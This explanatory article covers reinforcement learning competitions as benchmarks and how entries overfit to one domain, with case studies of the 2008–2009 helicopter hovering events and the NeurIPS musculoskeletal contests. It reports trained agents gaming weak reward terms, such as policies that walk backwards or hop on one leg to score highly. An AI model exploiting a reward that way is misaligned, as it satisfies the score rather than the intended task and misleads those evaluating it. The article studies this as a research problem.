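# Reinforcement learning competitions as research benchmarks and the risk of overfitting to one domain

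## How reinforcement learning competitions work and what overfitting one means

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to make a series of decisions by trial and error. The agent acts in a setting called the environment, and after each action it receives a number, called the reward, that measures how well it is doing. In a reinforcement learning competition, organisers set many teams the same task, collect their agents (or the code that trains them) and rank the entries by reward. The tasks have included hovering a helicopter, running a power grid and playing Minecraft.

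Many of these tasks remain in use after the contest ends. According to *Towards robust and domain agnostic reinforcement learning competitions* (2021), competitions have supplied the field with standard benchmarks and shaped its direction, but most entries work only in the domain of their own contest. First place is therefore hard to interpret, because the winners may have found a better learning method or may only have learned a great deal about one task, such as flying a particular helicopter.

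### Agents, environments and episodes

The interaction between agent and environment runs in a loop. At each time step the agent receives an observation of the environment's current state. Its policy, a rule that is nowadays often a neural network, turns what the agent has observed into an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a new observation and a reward. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, states the aim as finding the policy that maximises the expected sum of rewards,

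E[ R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(s_T, a_T) ],

where s_t is the state at step t, a_t is the action, and the expectation averages over everything random in the environment and the policy. One run from start to end is an episode. A robot's episode, to take an example from *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), ends when the robot reaches its goal or falls over. If the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action, and on nothing earlier, the environment is a Markov decision process (MDP). A set of states, a set of actions, the transition probabilities and the rewards define it completely.

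Much research takes place in simulators, programs that compute the next state from the current state and the action. A number called the seed determines a simulator's random choices, such as where an episode starts, so reusing the seed reproduces those choices. Simulators are easy to get. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes an open-source library that offers a collection of them through one standard interface.

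One of the environments in that library is Mountain Car, which Andrew Moore introduced in his doctoral thesis of 1990. A car sits at the bottom of a valley and has to reach a flag on the right-hand hill, but its engine is weaker than gravity, so it must rock back and forth to gather speed. The Farama Foundation's *Mountain Car* page prints the entire physics in two lines:

v_{t+1} = v_t + 0.001 (a_t − 1) − 0.0025 cos(3x_t)

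x_{t+1} = x_t + v_{t+1}

Here x is the car's position, v its velocity, and a the action: 0 pushes left, 1 does nothing, and 2 pushes right. The car starts at rest somewhere between −0.6 and −0.4, and the flag is at 0.5. Each step gives a reward of −1, and the episode ends when the car reaches the flag or after 200 steps. A score of −200 means the car never reached the flag, and a score closer to zero means it got there faster.

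### From a benchmark to a competition

Mountain Car is a benchmark because anyone can run it at home, as often as they like, and publish the result. But the researcher who wants the method to look good also picks the task, the metric and the settings. Stolovitzky, Saez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *AI Competitions and Benchmarks*, call this the "self-assessment trap" and note that people fall into it without meaning to. In a competition, the organisers score every entry by the same metric, on test material that they keep from the entrants. In supervised learning, where a program learns from labelled examples, this hold-out is a set of examples with hidden labels. In reinforcement learning, it consists of seeds, levels or whole games that the teams have not seen.

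*Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022) describes a 2022 contest on controlling a power grid that followed the usual sequence of stages. During a warm-up phase, teams tried a starting kit with a simple baseline agent and sample scenarios, and could ask the organisers for other software packages or more computing power. The organisers then fixed the software packages and computing power and opened the development phase, in which teams trained agents on their own machines, submitted them and saw their scores on a leaderboard. For the final phase, each team submitted once, and the organisers ran that submission on new scenarios.

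Organisers allow each team only one final submission because leaderboard scores leak information about the test set. If a team submits a hundred equally good variants, some will score higher by luck, and picking the highest scorer fits the test set without improving performance on the task. Statisticians call this the multiple testing problem. Escalante, Guyon and colleagues (2024), in *Challenge design roadmap*, mention a partial remedy, which is to report leaderboard scores only in coarse steps. They recommend a two-phase design, in which each team makes one submission on a fresh test set at the end, and judge that overfitting to the leaderboard has largely disappeared since organisers adopted it.

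That conclusion covers machine learning contests in general, most of which give entrants a data set, whereas reinforcement learning contests often give them the simulator. *Learning to Run challenge* (2018) reports that entrants in the 2017 contest on teaching a simulated skeleton to run could use the simulator freely on their own machines. A team that has already run the simulator with millions of random seeds will see little new in the final test, even if the test uses new seeds.

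### Why a public simulator matters so much

*Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning* (Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues, 2011), written by four researchers involved in the early competitions, gives the fullest treatment of the problem. It starts from a comparison with supervised learning, where the scarcity of data acts as an accidental safeguard against overfitting. Because the data are limited, the designer of a method never knows exactly which distribution they came from. To do well on new data, the method has to work across the whole range of distributions that could have produced the data in hand.

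A simulator removes this safeguard. The designer can generate unlimited data and test different learning rates, state representations and initial assumptions. Each trial teaches the designer more about the test conditions, so by the time of the test there may be little left for the agent to discover.

Mountain Car shows how extreme overfitting to one domain can be. Its equations are public, so a good policy can be calculated without any learning. *A Genetic Fuzzy System for Interpretable and Parsimonious Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2023) used a version of the task with only the left and right pushes, divided position and velocity into 1,000 bins each, and calculated a nearly optimal policy directly from the known dynamics. The policy scored about −96. If someone submitted it as a "learning algorithm", it would earn that score from the first episode. A real learner might fail in the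 first 50 of 500 episodes, then play just as well, and still average about −106. No algorithm that has to learn the task can win this comparison, so the top-ranked "algorithm" would be one that can't learn at all. Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues (2009), in *Generalized Domains for Empirical Evaluations in Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier and shorter version of the argument, add that it would fail catastrophically on almost any other task.

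A milder and more common form of overfitting occurs when a researcher adjusts the settings until the learning curve looks good and reports the best one. Whiteson and colleagues say that such bias is usually unintentional. They still assume a designer who cares only about the score, reasoning that if even this person cannot game a test, other researchers need not worry about their own motives. They also grant that a single environment can yield meaningful results if designers make a good-faith effort to ignore what they know about it. However, outsiders cannot check whether designers have made that effort.

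The 2009 paper gives a further reason why the problem is worse in reinforcement learning than in supervised learning. Finding new settings for an image-sorting method takes some computing time. But a reinforcement learning agent often has to perform while it learns, so finding new settings means letting it act badly for a while, possibly with a physical machine. An agent that needs this for every new problem has failed at its purpose. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still describes tuning to individual environments as prominent, and proposes that researchers report the single best setting across a group of environments.

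### Data, environment and uncertainty overfitting

Researchers test a method on a problem like Mountain Car to learn how it would perform across some range of conditions, not because they need a Mountain Car policy. Whiteson and colleagues call that range the target distribution, and they use the term evaluation overfitting for cases where an algorithm does well in the evaluation but not on the target distribution. It takes several forms, which differ in what has become too specialised and to what.

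Data overfitting occurs when what an agent learns, such as a policy, fits one sample of data so closely that it fails on new data from the same environment. An example would be a Mountain Car agent replaying a memorised sequence of pushes that works only from three particular starting positions. Whiteson and colleagues consider this a minor problem in reinforcement learning because an evaluator with a simulator can always generate new episodes. But this only helps if organisers do so, and in the open stage of the skeleton contest they graded every submission on the same three seeds.

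In environment overfitting, the learning method itself, including its settings and built-in assumptions, fits the tested environment so closely that it does badly in other environments it was meant to handle. Testing with new seeds does not help, because the underlying environment stays the same. For example, the precomputed policy gets out of the valley from any starting point but is useless as a learning method.

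Uncertainty overfitting can arise only after an evaluator has taken precautions against overfitting. Suppose the organisers of a helicopter contest vary the wind from trial to trial but have only a rough idea of what winds a real helicopter meets. If they publish their assumed range of winds, teams can tailor their methods to that range, and those methods may do poorly in real weather. The entries have then overfitted the organisers' guess about how winds are distributed, even though the evaluation contained many environments.

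### Generalized environments and three ways to test

The remedy that Whiteson and colleagues propose is to evaluate on many environments drawn at random. They first worked it out for the 2008 Reinforcement Learning Competition, where the helicopter task had a different, unknown wind in each trial. Formally, a generalized environment is a pair

G = ⟨Θ, µ⟩,

where Θ is a set of environments, each member θ of which is an MDP, and µ is a probability distribution over that set. For each trial the evaluator draws a new θ according to µ, and the agent's score summarises its results over all the trials. Since the agent doesn't know which θ it has met, it has to find out by acting, which is to say that it has to learn. The distribution also puts on record how much generality the evaluator wants. Murphy describes much the same object under a newer name, the contextual MDP, and gives as an example a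 video game that generates its levels at random for every episode.

The size of rewards is arbitrary. Mountain Car, for example, gives a reward of −1 per step and could as well give −1,000. If scores are simply averaged across different environments, the environment with the largest numbers decides the ranking. An average is reasonable when the environments resemble one another, as helicopters in different winds do. For a mixed collection, Whiteson and colleagues suggest counting how often one agent beats another on the same environment. This removes the problem of scale but ignores how large the wins were.

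They describe three ways to run such a test. Under the open method, everyone knows G. Designers can tune their agents on as many environments drawn from G as they like, and the evaluator then tests the agents on newly drawn ones. This protects against data overfitting and environment overfitting, because designers can't know in advance which θ will be drawn. Nothing has to be kept secret, so researchers in different years can compare their results. The open method doesn't protect against uncertainty overfitting, because designers can tailor their agents to G itself.

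Under the secret method, the organisers hide G, give the designers only a fixed set of sample environments for tuning, and test on other samples. An agent fitted too closely to the tuning samples will do badly, so designers have to allow for the various distributions that could have produced them, much as in supervised learning. This guards against all three kinds of overfitting, and the organisers don't even have to write down Θ and µ, provided that they can produce suitable environments somehow. However, a neutral party must run the test, and the method works only as long as nothing leaks, so it suits a single event but makes comparisons across years nearly impossible. The period of secrecy can be short. For the 2008 competition, *First Dump of the Secret Code* (Tanner, 2008) announced on 14 July 2008 that the organisers' private code was now public, including the scripts that had generated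 the test environments. Releasing the code was good practice, but it meant that nobody could use the same test as a secret one again.

The meta-generalized method tries to avoid the need for secrecy by replacing the single generalized environment with a distribution over many of them, H = ⟨Γ, τ⟩, where each member of Γ is a complete G and τ gives their probabilities. In the helicopter case, one G might describe a calm region and another a stormy one. The evaluator draws a region, keeps it fixed while the agent flies a series of trials there, each with its own wind, and then draws another region. A single distribution of winds could not replace the two layers, because trials in the same region are related, and a good agent will use the early ones to learn what sort of region it is in. The method covers all three kinds of overfitting without secrecy. But somebody has to specify H, and the number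 of trials may be prohibitive. The method also seems to shift the difficulty to H, since designers can still tailor their agents to it, and it too may be wrong.

### Fitting and overfitting

Whiteson and colleagues define fitting as adapting an algorithm to the target distribution at the expense of environments outside it, and overfitting as adapting it to the evaluation at the expense of the target distribution. By this definition, fitting is always desirable and overfitting never is. The target may be narrow, so specialisation is not in itself a fault. They quote with approval Lane and Smart's view that the field would do well to split into sub-disciplines for special cases. If a test coincides with a real problem that somebody needs to solve, the score matters in itself. If the target contains only one environment, an agent has nothing to find out about it, and a designer who knows its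 dynamics can compute a policy by planning, without any learning.

An entry and its score are therefore not enough to determine whether the entry is overfitted. *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives a simple rule as the solution to Mountain Car: push in whichever direction the car is already moving. Suppose a team submits this rule, the test uses the standard car, and the car reaches the flag every time. If the stated target is this car in this valley, the rule fits the target, and it doesn't matter that the rule doesn't learn.

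Suppose the stated target is instead a fleet of cars, half of which have a velocity sensor wired backwards. (Whiteson and colleagues inverted readings in a similar way in an experiment on a learner that adapts to the range of its inputs.) The submitted rule still gets the same score on the standard car. In the miswired cars, it always pushes against the motion, which brakes the car, and it scores −200 in every episode. The rule is therefore overfitted relative to the fleet. A slightly longer entry would do far better by following the rule for one episode and reversing it permanently if the car has not got out after 200 steps. Over a hundred episodes, that entry fails once in each miswired car and never in the others. It fits the fleet, but it would be overfitted if the target were control problems in general, because most of them have no valley.

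## Helicopter hovering in the RL Competitions of 2008 and 2009

In the helicopter events of the 2008 and 2009 Reinforcement Learning Competitions, an agent had to keep a simulated helicopter hovering in place. The wind differed between test runs, and the agent could learn about it only by flying. Koppejan and Whiteson's team won the event in 2008 and came second in 2009. In 2011 they published reruns of their entries on the organisers' test problems, which were public by then, in *Neuroevolutionary Reinforcement Learning for Generalized Control of Simulated Helicopters*. The reruns can be used to examine how much each ranking depended on the method, the choice of winds and luck.

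### From shared problems to hidden ones

The first event in the series, held in 2005, did not separate training from testing, so teams could tune their agents on the problems that decided the ranking. For 2006 the organisers set separate test problems, and eight teams took part. In *The First Annual Reinforcement Learning Competition*, White announced a pentathlon for that year, which the agent that performed best across all five domains would win.

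The next competition ran from November 2007 to July 2008 and drew 21 teams. According to *Report on the 2008 Reinforcement Learning Competition* (Whiteson, Tanner and White, 2010), the organisers fundamentally redesigned the evaluation to encourage robust learning methods, which earlier competitions had not done systematically. Between training and the final test, they added a proving phase in which teams could run their agents on hidden problems and see their scores on a public leaderboard. The final ranking came from problems that no team had yet encountered. The proving and test problems could still be closely related. Tanner later explained that the organisers had made one batch of hidden Tetris variants and used ten for proving and another ten for the test. The 2009 competition kept the framework, replaced half of the events and drew 51 teams. The last competition in the series took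 place in 2014.

The programme of the 2008 closing workshop, ICML's *Second Annual Reinforcement Learning Competition* (2008), lists six events: Mountain Car, Tetris, helicopter hovering, keepaway (a ball-possession game from simulated robot football), a real-time strategy game and a "polyathlon". In the polyathlon, an agent faced a series of tasks that the organisers did not disclose. Teams therefore couldn't build in a controller for each task, and their agents had to learn every one from scratch. In Tetris and helicopter hovering, teams knew the domain but not its parameters. The polyathlon returned in 2009, and that year's software, preserved as ComplexCollaborativeAgents' *RL-Competition 2009 Training Distribution*, includes a training version so that teams could practise for the format.

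Although the test problems were hidden, entrants in 2008 could use as much computing power and time as they liked. Sarjant (2008), in *BibTeX entry*, a thread on the competition's mailing list, objected that an agent could think for hours or days before placing one Tetris piece, and that this allowed agents with a nearly fixed policy. A team from the French institute INRIA had taken advantage of this, which Sarjant considered legitimate. One of the organisers replied that they had anticipated this and chosen not to measure computation, but granted that their version of Tetris had not forced anyone to use "good old fashioned RL".

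### The hovering task

Martín H. and de Lope (2009) report in *Learning Autonomous Helicopter Flight with Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* that the helicopter simulator came from Stanford University. It simulates the XCell Tempest, a radio-controlled model, using equations based on data from real flights. Each episode represents ten minutes of flight. The agent reads the helicopter's state and sets four controls ten times a second, or 6,000 times per episode. Three of the controls turn the helicopter about its three axes, and the fourth changes its vertical speed. The state is a list of numbers such as position and velocity. Koppejan and Whiteson work with nine of them, while Martín H. and de Lope count twelve.

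All these numbers are zero when the helicopter hangs motionless at the target. The reward at each step is

R = −Σ sᵢ²,

where sᵢ is the i-th number in the state. A perfect hover therefore scores 0, and every deviation costs its own square. A helicopter that sits two metres from the target loses 4 points per step, and one that sits four metres away loses 16.

The helicopter crashes if it moves faster than 5 metres per second along any axis, strays more than 20 metres from the target, tilts more than 30 degrees or spins too fast. A crash ends the episode, and the agent receives the worst possible reward for every remaining step. The penalty for a crash at the start is about 10 million points. Good agents lost only a few hundred points in a whole episode, so this rule strongly influenced the results of both contests.

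For the 2008 event, the organisers added a steady horizontal wind. They drew its speed along each of two axes uniformly from −5 to 5 metres per second and kept this and the rest of the set-up secret. Teams received ten training environments, each with its own wind. The final test consisted of 15 runs of 1,000 episodes, with a new wind drawn for each run. This was an example of the secret method of testing. Every episode counted towards the score, including those an agent spent learning about the wind.

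### Ten policies prepared in advance

Koppejan and Whiteson used neuroevolution, in which a program keeps a population of neural networks, lets each one fly the helicopter, and makes slightly altered copies of those that score well. The search needed tens of thousands of episodes to find a strong policy, far more than the 1,000 in a test run, and many of the candidates flew badly or crashed. An agent that evolved its policy during the test would have accumulated penalties before it found a useful policy.

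The team therefore evolved ten policies beforehand, one for each training environment. In every test run, the agent flew each policy once during the first ten episodes, then used the one with the best score for the other 990, so it never had to estimate the wind.

For this to work, each policy had to be safe in winds it had not evolved for. Koppejan and Whiteson tested that before choosing a type of network. Single-layer networks, which link the inputs directly to the controls, often crashed when the wind changed. When they used a network with intermediate layers, none of the specialised policies crashed in any of the ten training winds, so the policies were robust enough to try. Choosing the right one still mattered, because their average scores across all ten winds were roughly ten times worse than in the winds they had evolved for.

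Much of that robustness came from the expertise of earlier researchers, who had designed the layered network by hand for helicopter control. The team also tried two methods that evolve a network's wiring as well as its weights, but neither found anything better. The team also benefited from a baseline policy that the organisers gave every entrant, which hovered poorly but did not crash. The team started evolution from this policy, and some searches that began without it got stuck at very bad solutions.

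The entry won, and each of the other five entries that completed the test collected at least 100 times as much negative reward. Only one of those five avoided crashing. A team from the Complutense University of Madrid, whose method Martín H. and de Lope describe, also used neuroevolution but ran it during the test, starting from the baseline policy and allowing only very small changes. Its entry kept level with the winner for about a third of the test, then crashed three times and finished fourth.

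The winner's margin is better evidence of how much exploration lowers an agent's score in this task than of how well the winner learned. In each test run, the winning agent learned only which of ten ready-made policies to use. The longer Mountain Car entry similarly had only to choose between two rules. The organisers had kept the distribution of winds secret, but it had only two dimensions, so ten samples were enough to cover it reasonably well. The entry suited the task of hovering in steady winds of up to 5 metres per second, but the 2008 result could not show whether it would cope with other kinds of weather.

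It was not even the best method for the 2008 winds. After the contest, Koppejan and Whiteson got a different approach to work, in which the agent learns a model, a set of equations that predicts the helicopter's next state, and then evolves a policy inside that model at no cost in real episodes. They borrowed the form of the equations from earlier helicopter research. For the forward speed u, for example, the change in one step is

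u_{t+1} − u_t = C u_t + g + D + noise,

where g is the part of gravity that acts in that direction, and the agent estimates C and D from flight data. The equations contain no term for wind. But a steady wind pushes a hovering helicopter in nearly the same way at every step, and the constant D can absorb that push.

With one episode of data, the models were sometimes too inaccurate, and this approach did worse than the winning entry. When the agent refitted the model and evolved a new policy after each episode, it found an accurate model within a few episodes and clearly beat the winning entry over 100 test environments. The team had not managed to learn reliable models by the time of the contest, so it entered the simpler method.

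### A wind that changes during flight

For 2009 the organisers kept the helicopter and changed the wind. It now rose and fell during the flight, along both axes, according to

wind(t) = A sin(f t + φ) + c,

with t in seconds. They again drew the parameters uniformly and kept them secret: A between −5 and 5 metres per second, f between 0 and 20π, φ between 0 and 2π, and the central value c between 0 and 5. The upper limit of f corresponds to ten oscillations a second. In half of the possible environments, the wind swung from one extreme to the other in less than the tenth of a second between two of the agent's decisions.

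This one change made the previous year's winning method unreliable. Koppejan and Whiteson evolved a policy for each of the ten new training environments and made 80 trial runs, each time excluding the policy evolved for the wind being tested. The helicopter crashed in about 10% of the runs, because a policy evolved for one wind was no longer safe in all the others. In the other runs it still flew well, losing about 216 points per episode. That is 0.036 points per step, the penalty for hovering 19 centimetres from the target with every other reading at zero.

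The model-learning method, which had been the best on the 2008 winds, failed in a different way. A single constant can't represent a force that keeps changing, so the learned models were inaccurate, and the policies evolved in them lost about 448 points per episode. But none crashed in 80 runs, so the method still outscored the 2008 winner on average. The team suspected that the wind had changed in some new way and tried other equations, including one with a steady vertical wind, but found none that worked better and understood why only after the organisers published the formula.

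Both methods relied on the wind being constant in the 2008 environments, which the teams had not been told. In 2009 the organisers made the wind vary as a sine wave, and each method showed a weakness that had not appeared the year before. Both still controlled the helicopter with some success, but winning in 2008 did not guarantee safe flight in 2009, even in the same domain with the same helicopter.

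For the contest, the team combined the two methods in a hybrid agent. It began each test run by flying two ready-made policies, which had never crashed in any training environment, for one episode each. It then fitted a model to the data from those two episodes, ran evolution three times inside the model, and flew each of the three resulting policies once. It used the best of the five policies for the rest of the run.

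The team also added a safeguard. If the helicopter's position, velocity or rate of turn along any axis went outside the range from −0.5 to 0.5, the agent switched to a cautious policy for the rest of that episode and then discarded the policy it had been using. The cautious policy, which the team had evolved in still air, flew better than the organisers' baseline policy and had never crashed in training. In the 80 trial runs, the safeguard prevented the one crash that would otherwise have occurred.

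### The twentieth run

Only three of the 51 teams in the 2009 competition produced a helicopter agent that completed the test, which this time had 20 runs. One of the three was several orders of magnitude behind the other two, which were the hybrid and a new version of the agent from Madrid. Over the first 19 runs, the Madrid agent collected 85% more negative reward than the hybrid.

In the third episode of the twentieth run, the hybrid was testing the first of its newly evolved policies when the helicopter entered a dangerous state. The agent detected this and switched to the still-air policy, but that policy could not recover, and the helicopter crashed. The penalty outweighed the hybrid's lead from the previous 19 runs, and it came second. A loss of 216 points per episode would total about 4.3 million points over all 20,000 episodes of the test, less than half the penalty for a crash in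 the first moments of a single episode.

Koppejan and Whiteson wanted to know whether they had simply been unlucky. In reruns on the organisers' test winds, the hybrid crashed in 1% of runs and the 2008 method in 2.67%. If the hybrid has a 1% chance of crashing in each run, its chance of at least one crash in 20 runs is

1 − 0.99²⁰ = 18.21%.

They call the result "moderately unlucky". The same calculation for the 2008 method gives about 42%, so the hybrid was a real improvement if both rates are right.

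The crash rates are uncertain. The team describes 60 reruns of each method, but no whole number of crashes in 60 runs gives either 1% or 2.67%. Three and eight crashes in 300 runs would give exactly those rates, and a follow-up experiment used 300 runs. If the 1% rate comes from three crashes in 300 runs, a standard 95% confidence interval is about 0.2% to 2.9%, which implies a 4% to 44% chance of at least one crash in a 20-run contest.

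The reruns also showed that the still-air policy was at fault. The alarm went off well before each crash, but the team had evolved that policy to score well in calm conditions, and it was not robust enough to rescue a helicopter already in difficulty. Koppejan and Whiteson then replaced it with the organisers' baseline policy, which every entrant had received with the software. With this change, the hybrid did not crash in 300 runs, and its average score roughly matched the Madrid agent's score in the contest, so the baseline policy would probably have saved first place.

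The team had passed over the baseline policy because the still-air policy seemed equally safe in the training environments, which turned out to be "misleadingly easy". This was ordinary data overfitting. The team picked the policy that looked better in ten environments, which were too few to reliably reveal a rare failure. The hidden test exposed the mistake only on the last of its 20 runs, so the hybrid would have won a 19-run test despite the flaw.

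### Ranking agents by a rare event

Koppejan and Whiteson could not do the same reruns with the winning agent. The Madrid team shared its training code, but the agent's behaviour also depended on network weights from an improvised round of training before the contest, and the team could supply neither the weights nor enough detail to repeat that training. Within two years, researchers could therefore no longer study the agent that had won a public competition on a test designed to reward robust learning.

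Koppejan and Whiteson instead used the Madrid agent's contest score as an unbiased estimate of its average performance. The hybrid's average in the reruns was worse, so they conclude that the outcome "was not a fluke". But they were comparing the hybrid with the Madrid agent because that agent had won, and it had won partly because it completed 20 runs without a crash. An agent that crashes in 5% of runs has a 36% chance of doing that. Treating the winner's score as typical may therefore make the agent look safer than it is. Koppejan and Whiteson do consider that the Madrid agent may have been lucky. They think this unlikely because it survived the environment in which the hybrid crashed, but that is evidence from one environment.

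If the reported figures are accurate, the hybrid had the worse average but about an 82% chance of avoiding a crash, and it was likely to win if it avoided one. It would therefore have come first about four times in five if the organisers had repeated the contest many times with new wind conditions. The official ranking matched the averages only because the hybrid crashed, which had about an 18% probability.

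If the organisers had counted wins, as Whiteson and colleagues suggest for rewards on different scales, the hybrid would have won the 2009 event by 19 runs to 1. Counting wins, however, would treat a crash as just one lost run out of 20, when crashing a real helicopter would be a disaster. The summed score reflects that severity, but 20 runs are far too few to measure how often an agent crashes. An agent that crashes in 1% of runs needs about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of crashing at least once.

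The number of test runs also affects which agents are worth entering. The hybrid's small risk was worth taking in a contest of 20 runs, but over 300 runs it would have made defeat almost certain. Koppejan and Whiteson note that the best degree of caution depends on known features of a contest, such as the number of test runs, and suggest that agents could work it out for themselves. This is sound advice for a team that wants to win, but following it adapts an agent to the rules of an evaluation, because the number of runs in a contest has nothing to do with how a real helicopter should fly.

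Secret testing also needs a neutral party to run it, which is hard for a small research community to provide. Shimon Whiteson, who shared the 2008 helicopter win, also co-wrote the report on that year's competition. The credits in the 2009 software, as preserved by ComplexCollaborativeAgents, list José Antonio Martín H., of the Madrid team, as a member of the technical committee. Neither fact means that an entrant knew the hidden winds, and Whiteson's team clearly did not know them in 2009, when it was guessing at vertical gusts. But outsiders have to trust that the organisers and entrants were kept separate.

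### A harder version of the task

Koppejan and Whiteson conclude that the 2008 event varied too little, "despite the best efforts of competition designers". A safe policy for gathering data was easy to find, and one set of equations fitted every environment. The 2009 event made the equations harder to write down, but safe policies still existed, and a single episode was still enough to judge a candidate.

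They therefore built a third version, which has no wind but varies the helicopter itself. Each environment has its own values for the 12 parameters that govern how the helicopter responds, drawn from normal distributions around the usual values. They chose the width of these distributions through a series of experiments. With a standard deviation below 20% of each usual value, the evolutionary search could still evaluate a candidate policy with one flight in one randomly chosen helicopter, much as before. At 30%, the result of one flight was too noisy, and the search needed at least five flights per candidate to do well. The team settled on 30%, where no single policy was safe in every helicopter and even the first episode of data-gathering carried a risk.

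At that setting, the approach that had worked in both contests failed. A policy evolved only on the standard helicopter often crashed with the others, so the agent might not survive long enough to learn a model. The team got better results by evolving the data-gathering policy on randomly drawn helicopters and giving extra test flights to candidates whose ranking was still uncertain. Across 100 test environments, this policy outperformed the one evolved on the standard helicopter, though the difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04).

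Here the designers knew the distribution and tuned their method to it, as open testing allows, and the task was still harder than either secret one. Keeping the winds secret in 2008 protected the test less than a wider range of environments would have. But the team learned how wide the range should be only by trying its own methods at several settings, and organisers can hardly do that in advance for methods that entrants have yet to invent.

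All three versions involve only hovering, and the methods rely on a network and equations that specialists had developed for helicopters. Koppejan and Whiteson write that, strictly speaking, their results support no claims about other domains, because they had optimised the methods for these benchmarks.

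## Simulated muscles and skeletons, from Learning to Run to MyoChallenge

A simulated person who moves realistically could help surgeons estimate how a patient would walk after an operation, and help engineers test an artificial leg before building it. Between 2017 and 2025, seven competitions at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, asked teams to control computer models of the human body. The agent moves the joints in these models indirectly, by sending a signal to each muscle. The muscle's force builds up with a delay and depends on its length and speed.

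The task therefore has scientific value of its own, unlike Mountain Car. But if the aim is to reproduce human movement, an entry can overfit to the simulated task, such as running as far as possible, because the figure may score well by moving in ways that no person would.

### Learning to Run, 2017

The first contest, Learning to Run, drew 442 teams. A two-dimensional figure with 18 leg muscles and no arms had ten seconds to run as far as it could over soft balls fixed to the ground, sometimes with a weakened hip muscle. *Learning to Run challenge* gives the score as

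X(T) − λ ∫₀ᵀ √L(t) dt,

where X(T) is the distance in metres when the run ends, L(t) is the sum of the squared ligament forces at time t, and λ is 10⁻⁷. The organisers included the ligament term to discourage movements that would injure a real runner's joints, but they set λ far too low by mistake. According to the formula, ligaments pulling with a combined force of 1,000 newtons for the whole run would cost the figure one millimetre.

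The winning team, NNAISENSE, scored 45.97, against 20.08 for the organisers' baseline. It used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which improves the policy in small steps and collects fresh data for each one. Six of the nine leading teams that described their methods used deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which can reuse old data and so needs fewer runs of a slow simulator.

Some entries were fitted to the course more than to the task. In the open stage, the figure met its three obstacles near the start, before it had gathered speed. *Learning to Run challenge solutions* (Kidziński, Mohanty and colleagues, 2018) describes how the team deepsense.ai took advantage of this. Its best entry in that stage used a cautious agent for about the first 200 of the 1,000 steps, then gradually handed over to a faster agent trained without obstacles. In the play-off, the organisers used ten balls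 as obstacles and the figure had to cross them at full speed, so relying on the faster agent for the rest of the run was no longer safe.

To check whether the gaits looked human, the organisers also reran the submitted controllers on flat ground and compared the joint angles with those of 20 people running at 4 metres per second. As in people, the joints straightened to push off and bent to swing the leg forward. But the hips swung too far, the knees were too bent when the foot landed, and the deepest knee bend came about 80% of the way through the gait cycle rather than 65%. The organisers suspected that the two-dimensional model was partly to blame, since a leg that can't swing sideways needs more hip movement to clear the ground. The best entries did well in the race but only roughly matched human running, and the scoring gave teams almost no reason to match it more closely.

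### Adaptations for running and adaptations for learning

Many of the adaptations that raised scores in 2017 had little to do with running. The first agents from deepsense.ai jumped like kangaroos, with both legs together. When the team made the agent hold each action for four time steps, it explored more effectively and began to walk. The third-placed team, reason8.ai, used the body's symmetry by swapping left and right in each recorded time step and training on both the original and the mirrored version. In one comparison, the best score was 38.46 with the mirrored data and 30.90 without it.

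The second-placed team trained ten agents separately and combined them. At each step, each agent proposed an action, and the team used ten other networks, trained to predict future reward, to choose among the proposals. Over 100 runs, this reduced the number of falls from 25 to 4. Repeating actions and combining agents can help in many control tasks, and mirroring works for any body with two matching sides.

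Other adaptations were specific to this body or this software. The figures trained by deepsense.ai kept one leg stiff, so the team added a reward for bending the knees, which made training much faster. Reward shaping is a general technique, but each shaped reward contains knowledge about a particular task. Two teams noticed that the observation described only the next obstacle, so the agent lost track of a ball before its back leg had cleared it. They fixed this problem, which was specific to the interface, by adding the previous obstacle to the observation.

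Adam Stelmaszczyk and Piotr Jarosik, who came 22nd, loosened the simulator's accuracy setting from 0.1% to 3%, which made their simulations run about three times as fast. This mattered because the simulator used about 99% of the processor time. The same change could help with other slow simulators that have such a setting, but it would not help with learning on a physical machine.

### Hopping and walking backwards, 2018

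For the 2018 contest, AI for Prosthetics, the organisers made the figure three-dimensional and replaced its right lower leg with an artificial one. Distance no longer counted. In the final round, the figure had to follow a requested speed and direction, which changed about three times per run. According to Kidziński, Ong and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence for Prosthetics*, each step earned

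10 − |v_x − w_x|² − |v_z − w_z|² − 0.001 Σ aᵢ²,

where v is the figure's velocity, w is the requested velocity, and aᵢ is the activation of the i-th muscle, from 0 to 1. A run lasted up to 1,000 steps, so the maximum was 10,000 points.

The contest drew 425 teams, and the top 50 advanced to the final round. They submitted their agents as sealed software packages, so the teams could not learn about the test environment by interacting with it. Firework won with 9,981 points, using DDPG. NNAISENSE came second with 9,950, using PPO, and the tenth team still scored 9,809.

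NNAISENSE produced two policies, neither of which walked normally. One, nicknamed the Dancer, turned around in its first few steps and then walked backwards. The other, the Jumper, hopped on the healthy leg for the whole run and used the artificial one for balance. The Dancer averaged 9,954.5 points and the Jumper 9,949.0. The team blamed the reward function for these gaits, noting that people aren't rewarded for keeping a constant speed in real life.

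The organisers had added the effort term to keep the movement natural, but it was too weak. A policy that fully tensed all 19 muscles for the whole run would have lost only 19 points out of 10,000. Both policies fit the task of following a requested velocity in this simulator. But the organisers gave the simulated figure an artificial leg in order to predict how a person adapts to one, and if that is the target, both policies are overfitted.

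A natural gait could still help a team win, as Firework found. Agents that it trained from scratch at walking speed moved sideways like crabs or dragged a leg, and these gaits earned nearly the same reward. But the agents tended to fall when the requested speed changed. The team therefore used a curriculum, a series of training tasks that leads up to the real one. It first trained the agent to run as fast as possible, which produced a human-like gait at over 4 metres per second. It then lowered the target speed in five stages to 1.25 metres per second, and finally trained the agent on changing speeds. The resulting walk looked natural and was more stable. The team could not fully explain why running first worked so well.

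Teams could achieve a realistic gait with less computation by using recorded human movement. The seventh-placed team used it to guide training and reported needing 100 processor-hours, while NNAISENSE needed 130,000. In 2017 the organisers had regarded tracking recorded motion as the most likely form of cheating. In 2018 they allowed it, but most teams did not use it.

### Exploiting flaws in the simulator

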